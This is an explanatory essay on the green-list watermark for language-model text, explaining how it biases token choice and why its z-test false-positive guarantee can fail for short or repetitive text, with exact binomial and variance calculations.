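# The green-list watermark for language models and its false-positive guarantees

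## How the green-list watermark marks text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but a program with the right information can find it. Teachers might use it to spot machine-written essays, social media companies to find automated accounts, and AI developers to keep machine-written text out of the training data for their next model.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark, one of the best-known designs. The method makes a language model favour a pseudorandomly chosen "green" part of its vocabulary, and a statistical test then checks for an excess of green words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the chance that the test would flag a text with no watermark at about 3 in 100,000. Whether that figure holds, and for what sort of text, depends on seemingly minor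 details of the marking procedure.

### From scores to words

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. To extend a text, the model takes in everything so far (the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a token *k* with logit *l*ₖ:

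*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ)

Only the differences between logits affect the token probabilities, so adding 2 to every logit has no effect. Adding 2 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by *e*², or about 7.4.

The last step is to pick a token. Programs usually sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. They can also take the most likely token each time (greedy decoding), or extend several candidate sequences and keep the one with the highest overall probability (beam search). The watermark works with all three methods because it acts earlier, between the logits and the softmax. It doesn't change the model's internals, so a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining.

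### Colouring the vocabulary

In the basic version, the program that runs the model does the following for each new token:

1. It gets the logits from the model as usual.
2. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a scrambled-looking number. The same input always gives the same number.
3. It uses that number as the seed, or starting point, of a random number generator. A generator that starts from the same seed produces the same output every time, which is why the result counts as pseudorandom and not truly random.
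4. With the generator's output it splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green fraction γ (gamma) sets the size of the green list, usually a quarter or half of the vocabulary.
5. It adds a fixed bias δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones as they were.
6. It applies the softmax to the altered logits and samples the next token.

The process then repeats with the new token as the context, which gives a new split. "Dog" may be red after "lazy" and green after "a". But as long as the hash stays the same, the split after "lazy" is the same whenever "lazy" appears, in any text. Each pair of a context and the token that follows it therefore has a fixed colour.

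A toy vocabulary of four animal names illustrates the effect of the bias. Two of the names are green (γ = 0.5), and δ = 2. In the first case, the text so far is "She drew a picture of a", and all four names are plausible next words. In the second, the text is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", and only one name is plausible.

| Text so far ends in | Next word | Logit | Colour | Probability without watermark | Probability with watermark |
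|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | dog | 2.0 | red | 32.9% | 8.5% |
| "a" | cat | 1.8 | green | 27.0% | 51.4% |
| "a" | horse | 1.6 | red | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| "a" | bird | 1.4 | green | 18.1% | 34.4% |
| "lazy" | dog | 10 | red | 99.86% | 99.07% |
| "lazy" | cat | 3 | green | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| "lazy" | horse | 2 | green | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| "lazy" | bird | 1 | red | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After "a", the chance of a green word goes from 45% to 86%. After "lazy", it goes from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and the model still writes "dog" 99 times in 100. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, since the bias multiplies the odds of green against red by 7.4 each time. It just has very little to multiply in the second case. (If "dog" had happened to be green, its probability would have risen from 99.86% to slightly more, which is no more use.)

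The watermark therefore affects the text only where the model has a real choice of next word. When the next word is almost certain, the model writes it whether it is green or red, so its colour depends only on the split, as it would for a human writer. The amount of choice is called entropy. Low-entropy text, such as computer code or a passage the model has memorised, carries a weak mark that is harder to detect.

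This is also why the watermark does limited damage to the prose. It leaves near-certain words in place. When every token is equally likely, favouring a random half of them does no harm, because any token is as good as another. The damage occurs when the model has a moderate preference, which the bias sometimes overrides.

### Hard and soft versions

Kirchenbauer and colleagues begin with a cruder "hard" version, in which the program splits the vocabulary into equal green and red halves and never picks a red token. Someone who writes without regard to the lists should pick a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing *T* tokens with no red ones is 1 in 2 to the power *T*, or 1 in 4,096 for a dozen tokens.

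With "dog" on the red list, the hard version has to finish the fox sentence with "cat" (73% of the time) or "horse" (27%), and either one ruins the quotation. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives the example of "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama" in many collections of text. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the hard version cannot write "Barack Obama".

The soft version avoids this because a strong enough preference for a token outside the green list can outweigh the bias δ. Raising δ strengthens the mark, and as δ grows without limit, the soft version becomes the hard one, which bans those tokens. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a fairly small open model, with about 500 generated texts of roughly 200 tokens per setting, γ = 0.5 and ordinary sampling, the detector caught 76.7% of watermarked texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. Most of the gain came by δ = 2,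 and a large bias can distort the text. The same group's later paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 as its standard setting.

### The key and the context width

As described so far, anyone who knows which hash function and random number generator the program uses can work out every green list. A developer might want this, for instance to let social media companies run the detector themselves. To keep the lists private, a developer can add a secret key. The program then computes the seed from the key and the context, using a standard cryptographic function such as AES or SHA3, so that anyone without the key cannot reproduce the lists.

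An outsider could still try to infer the green lists. Collecting enough watermarked text and finding which tokens follow "lazy" unusually often would gradually reveal part of the green list for "lazy". The defence is to make each list depend on more than one preceding token. The number of preceding tokens used in the seed is called the context width, *h*. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that mapping every list by brute force requires submitting |*V*|^(1+*h*) tokens to the detector, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens for *h* = 1 and 125 trillion for *h* = 2.

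A wider context makes the watermark less robust to edits. Each token helps to set the green lists for the *h* positions after it, so changing one token can also change the colours of up to *h* others. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" recommends a width of 2 or 3 as a compromise for the simple scheme, though its own experiments use *h* = 1.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" also describes a scheme in which a token's colour depends partly on the token itself. The program can no longer draw up the green list in advance, so it tests candidates one at a time, starting with the most likely, and accepts the first green one. If it finds no green token with a logit within δ of the highest, it takes the most likely token, even though that token is red. The follow-up paper calls a scheme of this type, with a context width of 4, SelfHash, and calls the plain one-token scheme LeftHash. Most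 of its experiments use LeftHash.

### Finding the mark again

The detector counts the green tokens in a text. For each token, it rebuilds the green list from the preceding *h* tokens and checks whether the token is on it. This requires the key and hash, the values of γ and *h*, and the language model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but not the model itself. The tokenizer must be the same because a different one would produce different contexts and so different colours. The detector can work without the prompt and on an excerpt, because checking a token requires only the *h* tokens before it.

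That makes detection fast, with little compute, and lets a company publish a detector while keeping its model private. Detection also doesn't require the value of δ, so a developer can use a strong bias for essays and a weak one for code, or change the bias later, without changing the detector.

In one example in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper, a watermarked passage is 36 tokens long and γ is 0.25. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would be expected to use about 9 green tokens, but the passage has 28. The detector converts the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected value, and flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold.

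### What the test can get wrong

This type of statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the evidence may or may not overturn. Here the null hypothesis is that the text was produced without knowledge of the green-list rule. This includes both human writing and text from another language model that has no watermark or uses someone else's.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one the detector found. For example, if γ = 0.5 and each token independently has an even chance of being green, twelve green tokens out of twelve have a p-value of 1 in 4,096. The p-value is not the probability that the text is unwatermarked, which also depends on how common unwatermarked text is among the texts being checked.

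The test can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a text without the watermark that the detector flags anyway. A missed detection is a watermarked text that gets through. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so whoever sets it has to decide which one is worse. (A person who pastes a watermarked paragraph into an essay and gets flagged is not a false positive in this sense, whatever the teacher ought to make of it. The mark really is there.)

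Kirchenbauer and colleagues were much more worried about false accusations. The usual alternative to a watermark is a detector that checks finished text for signs of machine style, commonly wording whose predictability varies little from sentence to sentence. Human and machine prose differ only slightly on such measures, and the difference shrinks as models improve. These detectors can mistake unusual human writing for machine text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues single out non-native speakers and people who use software to help them write, and note that a false positive could get them into academic trouble if schools adopt these tools.

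The watermark was designed to make false positives improbable "regardless of the writing patterns of any given human". A style detector measures traits that vary between writers, whereas the green-list test measures a text's agreement with a colouring of tokens that takes no account of the writer. Someone with a small vocabulary and short, regular sentences should therefore have the same share of green tokens on average as a novelist, namely γ.

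A low false-positive rate also requires the green-token count to stay close to its average in nearly every text, which is a stronger condition than having the right average. This would hold if each token's colour were drawn independently. But a context-token pair always has the same colour, and the paper warns that a human text which repeats a green pair many times could trigger the detector.

Text watermarks have since gone into commercial use, largely because of European law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form. On 2 December 2026, this duty extended to systems already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), shows how companies can comply and calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens.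 The code requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" and mentions false positives in its glossary, but it sets no maximum. It also allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results may mislead. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking for new models from launch. OpenAI has its own text watermark, called textGrain according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. It detects about 80% of 200-token passages at a false-positive target of 1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. That target is more than 300 times the rate that the Maryland group advertised in 2023.

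## The z-test and the false-positive rate it promises

The false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from a one-proportion z-test, a standard way to judge whether an observed share differs from an expected one. The same test can check whether a coin lands heads too often. Here the expected share is the green fraction γ, and the test measures how far the share of green tokens in a text exceeds it.

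The test relies on three assumptions about unwatermarked text: each token is green with probability γ, the colours of different tokens are independent, and the green count roughly follows a normal distribution.

### From a count to a z-score

Give each token the value 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. The average value is γ. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A green token lies 1 − γ above it and occurs with probability γ, while a red token lies γ below it and occurs with probability 1 − γ, so for one token:

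variance = γ(1 − γ)² + (1 − γ)γ² = γ(1 − γ)

In a text of *T* tokens the expected green count is γ*T*. This holds whether or not the colours are independent, because averages always add up. Variances are fussier and add up only when the values are uncorrelated. If the colours are independent, the count has variance *T*γ(1 − γ), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Subtracting the expected count and dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-score:

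*z* = (green count − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

For a text of 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so *z* passes 4 at 129 green tokens. For γ = 0.25, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.12, so *z* passes 4 at 75.

Longer texts are easier to judge because, for a fixed percentage of green tokens, the surplus grows in proportion to *T* while the standard deviation grows only with √*T*. If γ = 0.5 and 60% of the tokens are green, the score is 1.4 for 50 tokens, 2.8 for 200 and 6.3 for 1,000.

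### Why the writer drops out

This argument treats a token's colour as random because the green lists are random. If we draw fresh green lists at random for any finished text, each token has probability γ of being on its green list, whatever the writer's reason for choosing it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* that the colours are independent draws, each green with probability γ, if the green lists at different positions are independent of each other and of the text, and all follow the same distribution. They explain that the green-list test therefore doesn't need a probability distribution for human prose, which no one can write down.

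This is the mathematical basis for the promise that the test works for any style of writing, but it is an idealisation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the lists as truly random, whereas in practice a pseudorandom generator with a fixed key produces them. Independence fails most obviously when a context-token pair repeats, because the pair has the same colour each time.

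Even without repeats, the colours are not independent. The program makes each green list exactly γ times the size of the vocabulary, so if one token is on the list, the others are slightly less likely to be. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which adapts the scheme to models that don't have to generate text from left to right, avoids this by drawing each token's colour separately and letting the size of the list vary.

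The effect is tiny for a large vocabulary. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) shows that if the same context occurs *m* times, each time with a different next token, the variance those tokens contribute is that of independent tokens multiplied by (|*V*| − *m*)/(|*V*| − 1), where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context that occurs ten times, the factor is 0.9998. The original test omits this factor, which makes it conservative, because the true spread is a little smaller than the formula for *z* assumes.

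### From a z-score to 3 in 100,000

The central limit theorem says that a sum of many independent values, none of them dominant, is approximately normal. After standardising, the curve has the density

φ(*z*) = (1/√(2π)) · exp(−*z*²/2)

and the chance of a score above 4 is the area under this curve to the right of 4. No simple formula gives the area exactly, but φ(*z*)/*z* comes close when *z* is large. Since φ(4) is about 0.000134, dividing by 4 gives 3.3 in 100,000. The accurate value is 3.17 in 100,000, or 1 in about 31,600, which the paper rounds to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

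The test uses only the upper tail because the watermark adds green tokens. A text with far too few green tokens is just as statistically unusual, but it isn't evidence of this watermark.

The area shrinks quickly as the threshold rises, from about 1 in 740 at *z* = 3 to 1 in 3.5 million at *z* = 5. A developer can apparently reduce false positives by requiring a few more green tokens, with only a modest increase in missed detections. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 requires seven more green tokens.

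### No theorem behind the rate

Kirchenbauer and colleagues list "a rigorous statistical measure of confidence" among their watermark's properties. Their paper contains two theorems, both about watermarked text. One gives a minimum for the expected number of green tokens, and the other limits how much the watermark can raise perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Neither theorem limits how often the detector flags text without a watermark.

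The rate of 3 in 100,000 rests only on the calculation above, which the paper gives in one sentence for the hard watermark and repeats for the soft one. The calculation applies a normal approximation to an idealised null hypothesis. The rate could be wrong because real text does not behave like independent coin tosses, or because the number of heads in such tosses is not quite normally distributed.

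The central limit theorem can't rule out the latter problem. It guarantees only that the approximation becomes good as *T* grows. The standard result on how fast this happens, the Berry–Esseen theorem, limits the error in any probability to a constant divided by √*T*, or about 0.05 for 200 tokens and γ = 0.25. An error of that size hardly matters for a probability of one half, but for a probability of 0.00003 the guarantee is worthless, since it permits a true rate 1,500 times as high. The real error is far smaller, but showing this requires an exact calculation.

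### Checking against exact probabilities

If the colours really are independent, there is no need for a normal curve at all. The green count then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least *s* green tokens out of *T* is

*P*(count ≥ *s*) = Σₖ₌ₛᵀ C(*T*, *k*) γᵏ(1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *T* tokens are green. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, proposed this exact p-value as a replacement for the z-test, which they said breaks down for short or repetitive texts.

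If γ = 0.5, a text of 16 tokens that are all green has a z-score of exactly 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give 16 tokens as the minimum length at which their hard watermark is detectable, though a rule of *z* > 4 strictly needs 17. The exact probability that 16 tokens are all green by chance is 1 in 65,536, or 1.5 in 100,000. This is about half the nominal rate, so the normal approximation overstates the false-positive rate in this case.

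With γ = 0.25, the normal approximation understates the false-positive rate. Six green tokens out of six give a z-score of 4.2, which is enough to flag the text. The chance of this is 1 in 4,096, nearly eight times the nominal rate. Six tokens is too few for a realistic test, but the approximation also understates the rate at realistic lengths, though by less. The table gives the exact chance of *z* > 4, in false positives per 100,000 texts, for independent colours. The normal approximation gives 3.2 in every case.

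| Tokens scored | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 28.5 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

(The rate jumps about a little from one length to the next, since the count can only move in whole tokens.)

At 200 tokens, the length that the original experiments used, the normal approximation is good for γ = 0.5 but gives only about half the true false-positive rate for γ = 0.25. With γ = 0.5, the distribution of the green-token count is symmetric, like the normal curve. With γ = 0.25, it is skewed because the expected count is 50, so the count can fall at most 50 below it but can rise up to 150 above it. The longer tail is on the right, the side that produces false positives. For γ = 0.25, a score above 4 has a chance of 6.2 in 100,000, and a score below −4 has a chance of only 0.9 in 100,000.

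A standard correction accounts for nearly all of this. The skewness of the binomial distribution is (1 − 2γ)/√(*T*γ(1 − γ)), which is zero for γ = 0.5 and 0.082 for γ = 0.25 and 200 tokens. To first order, skewness adds

(skewness/6) · (*z*² − 1) · φ(*z*)

to the normal tail. At *z* = 4 that comes to 2.7 in 100,000, for a total of 5.9, against the exact 6.2. Since the skewness shrinks only with the square root of the length, a text has to be four times as long to halve it. This is why the rate for γ = 0.25 is still half as high again as the nominal one at 1,000 tokens.

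The choice of γ therefore affects the false-positive rate as well as watermark strength and text quality. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared strength with quality and found that a green fraction of 0.1 was among the best settings. But by the exact calculation, this setting has the highest false-positive rate in the table, almost six times the nominal rate at 200 tokens.

The factor (*z*² − 1) also makes the approximation worse further out in the tail. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 would cut the false-positive rate to 0.29 in a million if the normal curve were exact. The true rate is 1.1 in a million, nearly four times as high.

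### The passage with 28 green tokens

In the original paper's example, 28 of 36 tokens are green, with γ = 0.25. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 17 trillion.

The formula gives *z* = (28 − 9)/√6.75 = 7.31, but the paper prints 7.4. The difference looks like rounding, but it nearly halves the normal tail probability, from 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ at 7.31 to 0.7 × 10⁻¹³ at 7.4. The exact binomial probability is 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 22 billion, so the paper's published probability is too small by a factor of more than 700.

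The error makes no practical difference for that passage, because one in 22 billion is ample reason to conclude that the text carries the watermark. But the printed p-value is wrong by almost three orders of magnitude, which matters if a reader uses it, for example, to compare the evidence from two passages or to correct for a very large number of tests.

The same figure includes an unwatermarked passage of 56 tokens, with a z-score of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.38. This corresponds to 15 green tokens where 14 were expected, for which the exact p-value is about 0.43. The normal approximation is adequate in the middle of the distribution, but watermark detection happens entirely in the tail, where the approximation is less reliable.

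In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland measured the z-score threshold needed to hold false positives to 1 in 1,000 at different text lengths. In theory the threshold is 3.09, but they found that short texts needed one closer to 4, which they attributed to a slight violation of the normal assumption. Exact binomial probabilities show the same effect. With ten tokens and γ = 0.25, seven green tokens give a z-score of 3.29, which is above 3.09, but the chance of seven or more is 3.5 in 1,000. To stay below 1 in 1,000, the detector has to require eight green tokens, for which *z* is 4.02.

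Some later detectors switch between the two methods. *WaterSeeker* (2024), which looks for watermarked passages inside long documents, uses exact binomial thresholds for segments shorter than 200 tokens and the normal approximation for longer ones, including those of exactly 200. It targets 1 false positive in a million, which gives a threshold of 4.75 under the normal approximation. With γ = 0.25, the exact false-positive rate for that threshold at 200 tokens is 2.2 in a million, so 200 tokens is rather early to switch.

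There is little reason to use the normal approximation, because a computer can evaluate the exact binomial formula instantly. Doing so removes the approximation error, at least if the colours are independent. The error is also modest at the usual threshold. A platform that checks a million unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens should expect about 32 false positives under the normal approximation and 62 under the binomial distribution with γ = 0.25. Both are far below the 10,000 expected from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If the binomial model described real text, the advertised rate would be roughly right.

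### The original experiment

To test whether it describes real text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took news-like web pages from C4, a large public collection, and cut a fixed number of tokens off the end of each. They gave the model the first part as a prompt and kept the removed part as human text for comparison. They then ran the detector on the model's output and the human text, using about 500 samples of each per setting.

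The paper's main table of error rates covers twelve settings, which combine two green fractions (0.25 and 0.5), three values of the bias and two methods of choosing tokens. The false-positive rate is 0.0 in every row at thresholds of both 4 and 5. According to the paper's text, no false positives occurred in the runs shown, but the table's caption allows for "a maximum of one" in any given run. The two statements are not quite consistent, and one false positive in 500 texts would be a rate of 0.2%, more than 60 times the advertised rate.

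Even finding no false positives in 500 texts would be weak evidence for a rate as low as 3 in 100,000. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent texts is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 95% confidence is possible only that the rate is below that limit, which is nearly 200 times 3 in 100,000. If the caption is right and there was one false positive, the limit rises to about 0.9%.

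If the detector actually flagged 1 human text in 1,000, about 30 times the advertised rate, a test on 500 human texts would still have a 61% chance of producing no false positives. The experiment could have revealed a badly broken detector, such as one that flagged 2% of human writing, but it had almost no power to distinguish a rate of 3 in 100,000 from one of 30 or 100 in 100,000.

Most of the twelve rows repeat the same test on human texts from the same source, because the bias δ and the sampling method affect only what the model writes and don't change a human text's score. Pooling the rows therefore helps less than their total of about 6,000 texts would suggest. Even if all of these texts were separate and independent, finding no false positives would lower the limit only to 0.05%, still 16 times the advertised rate.

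Checking the advertised rate directly requires a much larger sample. About 95,000 unwatermarked texts would have to produce no false positives to bring the 95% upper confidence limit down to that rate, and a sample of that size should contain about three false positives if the rate is correct. Fernandez and colleagues remarked in 2023 that all checks until then had used only about 500 unwatermarked texts. That includes the Maryland group's second paper, whose abstract reports how much text it takes to detect the watermark after human paraphrasing at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With about 500 unwatermarked texts, the smallest observable rate above zero is 1 in 500, so the 1 in 100,000 figure has to come from the theory.

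The original paper contains one hint that real text might not follow the theory. Its appendix gives z-scores for 17 different passages that the model wrote without the watermark. One scores 2.97 and another scores 3.68. The higher score corresponds to 126 green tokens out of 200, three short of a false positive. With independent colours and γ = 0.5, a text scores this high about 1 time in 7,000.

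Two passages are weak evidence, and both come from a table of the five prompts whose watermarked versions scored highest, not from a random sample. That selection may partly explain their scores. If a subject has stock phrases that happen to be green, any text about it will use them, with or without the watermark, and each repetition will raise the score.

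## Why repeated phrases produce false positives

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the name "Barack Obama" to illustrate their warning about repetitive human text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that uses the full name twenty times contains twenty green tokens that all come from one random draw, but the z-test counts them as twenty independent draws.

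Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored every repetition in their original experiments. In the instructions they later published with their code, however, they write that p-values for repetitive text "will be misleading" and advise users to score each distinct pair of tokens only once. To reproduce the original results, users have to turn off the setting that ignores repeated pairs.

### The variance of a repetitive text

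Suppose that a text of *T* scored tokens contains a number of distinct context-token pairs, and that pair *j* occurs *m*ⱼ times. Let *X*ⱼ be 1 if the pair is green and 0 if it is red. All *m*ⱼ copies have the same colour, so together they add either *m*ⱼ green tokens or none:

green count = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*X*ⱼ

Each *X*ⱼ has an average of γ over randomly drawn keys, and the *m*ⱼ add up to *T*. The expected count is therefore γ*T*, exactly as before. The variance is different. Multiplying a random value by *m* multiplies its variance by *m*², and the colours of distinct pairs are independent (apart from the tiny effect of the fixed list size), so

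variance = γ(1 − γ) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ²

The z-test uses γ(1 − γ)*T* as the variance of the green-token count, where *T* is the number of tokens scored. This is correct only if no pair of adjacent tokens repeats. If the *j*th distinct pair occurs *m*ⱼ times, the variance is γ(1 − γ)Σ*m*ⱼ², and any repetition makes Σ*m*ⱼ² larger than *T*. The z-score of an unwatermarked text then has a standard deviation of √(Σ*m*ⱼ²/*T*) instead of 1.

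The simplest case is a text that someone pastes twice. The second copy adds no new evidence, but it doubles the surplus of green tokens, while the standard deviation in the z-test's formula grows only by a factor of √2. A score of 2.83 therefore becomes 4. For a 100-token passage without internal repeats and γ = 0.5, the chance that the doubled text is a false positive is 0.18%, about 55 times the nominal rate. For a 50-token chorus that occurs four times, the chance is 1.6%.

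*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same explanation for false positives in a related scheme, which marks the sequence of actions an AI agent takes. The scheme favours the same subset of actions whenever the same recent actions recur, so a binomial test underestimates the variance and produces too many false positives. Using the exact binomial formula instead of the normal curve does not fix this, since both assume independent colours.

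### A list of forty names

Suppose a list has 40 names, each three tokens long and followed by a blank line made of two newline tokens. With *h* = 1, the list has 200 scored tokens. Forty of these are newlines that follow another newline, so the same pair occurs 40 times. The other 160 pairs are all different.

Σ*m*ⱼ² is then 40² + 160 = 1,760, which is 8.8 times what the z-test assumes, so the standard deviation of the z-score is 2.97 instead of 1.

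With γ = 0.5, the detector flags the list if at least 129 tokens are green. There are two cases:

- If the newline pair is green, it supplies 40 green tokens at once. The remaining 160 tokens need to supply only 89 more, when their expected number is 80. The chance of that is 8.9%.
- If the newline pair is red, the remaining 160 tokens would have to supply all 129. The chance is less than one in a trillion.

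Each case has probability one half, so the overall chance of a false positive is about 4.5%, some 1,400 times the nominal rate.

A normal curve with the correct variance gives a false-positive rate of 8.9%, twice the true rate, because the scores no longer follow a bell curve. They cluster around +2.8 if the newline pair is green and around −2.8 if it is red, with few in between. The variance is a good warning sign, but an accurate p-value for a text like this requires the actual distribution of scores.

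The table shows how the chance of a false positive depends on the number of copies of one repeated pair. Each text has 200 scored tokens and no other repeats.

| Copies of the repeated pair | Σ*m*ⱼ²/*T* | False positives, γ = 0.5 | False positives, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 1.0 | 0.0025% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.015% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.14% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 8.8 | 4.5% | 21% |

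A green fraction of 0.25, the Maryland group's later standard, makes the problem worse. The repeated pair is green for only one key in four, but for those keys each copy adds 0.75 to the surplus instead of 0.5, and the z-test divides by a smaller standard deviation. With 40 green copies, the average score is already 4.9, so the detector flags the list most of the time.

Repetition also causes missed detections, because a repeated red pair lowers the score. In the original experiments with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200, or about 80%. A watermarked model might write the list of names at that rate, except for newlines that are too predictable for the bias to change. If the newline pair were red, the expected count would be about 128 green tokens, just short of the 129 required, and the detector would miss more than half of such lists.

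### Longer texts and finite contexts

A longer text normally gives the test more evidence, but repetition can reverse this. If one pair makes up a fixed share *f* of a text, it occurs *fT* times and adds *f*²*T*² to Σ*m*ⱼ². It therefore adds *f*²*T* to Σ*m*ⱼ²/*T*, an amount that grows in proportion to the text's length.

If one token pair accounts for 2% of the tokens, with γ = 0.5 and no other repetition, the false-positive rate rises with the length of the text. In a text of 200 tokens, the pair occurs four times and the rate is about 4 in 100,000, close to the nominal rate. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it occurs 200 times and the rate is 1.1%. A real text of that length would have many other repeated pairs too, so 1.1% is probably an underestimate.

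Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* that the number of independent random draws behind a text can't keep growing with its length, because there are only |*V*|^*h* possible contexts. They call it a pseudorandom collision when two positions in a text have the same context and so receive the same pseudorandom value.

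Only some collisions harm the green-list test. Cai and colleagues distinguish positions that share only a context from positions that share both the context and the next token. In the list of names, the context "newline" occurs 80 times. Forty times the next token is another newline, always with the same colour. The other forty times it is the first token of a name, and each of those tokens is assigned to the green or red list separately.

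These forty colours are nearly independent. According to the formula in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, fixing the size of the green list lowers their combined variance by less than 0.1% for a vocabulary of 50,000. Only repeats of the whole pair increase the variance.

This doesn't hold for the inverse-transform watermark, which Cai and colleagues also analyse. In that scheme, each context produces a random ordering of the vocabulary and a single random number. Different tokens after the same context are scored against the same number, so their scores remain dependent.

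### A p-value of 10⁻²¹

Real texts can produce far stronger false positives than the list of names. Fernandez and colleagues print an unwatermarked text about *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects, that begins with an ordinary sentence and then repeats the same few tokens over and over. With γ = 0.25, *h* = 2 and 256 tokens, its p-value is 10⁻²¹, which would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark if taken at face value.

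A p-value that low requires at least 130 or so green tokens, where the expected number is 64. With independent colours this would essentially never happen. But if a single pair fills 90 of the 256 positions and happens to be green, the other 166 tokens need to supply only their usual quarter to bring the total to about 131. The chance of that one colour is 1 in 4. (The actual text may owe its score to several repeated pairs, in which case the odds are somewhat different.)

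Fernandez and colleagues single out formatted data as a typical example of the problem of repeated phrases. In bullet lists, for instance, the same line breaks and symbols introduce every item. Cai and colleagues add computer code and mathematical writing. Tables, forms and legal boilerplate also repeat fixed wording around a few changing entries.

News articles can also repeat phrases. One of the prompts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments is a hockey report that gives the time of an update in one time zone after another, from "5:28 PM PT" to "21:28 BRT". The number 28 follows a colon twelve times in that line. If the tokenizer treats the colon and the number as separate tokens, the line contains the same token pair twelve times. The human continuation, which served as unwatermarked text for comparison, soon starts another similar line.

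Unusual names can add several repeats per mention because tokenizers often split them into several tokens. In Fernandez and colleagues' example, the tokenizer splits "Nesothrips" into "Nes", "oth" and "rips". With *h* = 1, every further mention repeats two token pairs, and an article about the genus can hardly avoid repeating the name.

Literary repetition is milder. Cai and colleagues list examples from *The Great Gatsby*, *Moby-Dick* and *Julius Caesar*, where Mark Antony keeps repeating that Brutus "is an honourable man". With *h* = 1, a seven-token phrase that occurs twice in a 200-token passage repeats six token pairs. This raises Σ*m*ⱼ² from 200 to 212 and, by the normal approximation, the false-positive rate from 3.2 to 5.1 in 100,000. A song or a poem with a long refrain is more at risk, as the chorus example shows.

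The average score doesn't depend on the writer, but the spread of scores is wider for someone who relies on a small set of phrases, so the claim that the test works for any style of writing needs qualifying.

### Wider contexts

The first remedy that Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose is a larger context width, because longer sequences of tokens are less likely to recur. Cai and colleagues found that the share of repeated contexts in text from OPT-1.3B falls as the context width increases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer their second remedy, which is to skip pairs that the detector has already scored.

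A phrase of *L* tokens that recurs in different surroundings produces *L* − *h* repeated pairs, or none if *L* is no larger than *h*. If "Barack Obama" is two tokens long, it therefore produces no repeated pairs with *h* = 2, because the token before "Barack" helps determine the colour of "Obama". In the list of names, the context of the second newline in each blank line also includes the last token of the name when *h* = 2. If those last tokens all differ, the forty pairs also differ, and the false-positive rate for γ = 0.5 drops from 4.5% to 0.0025%.

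Putting an asterisk in front of each name brings the problem back. The sequence "newline, newline, asterisk" now occurs about forty times, and with *h* = 2 the asterisk has the same colour every time. A width of 3 would fix this unless every name on the list began with "Nesothrips".

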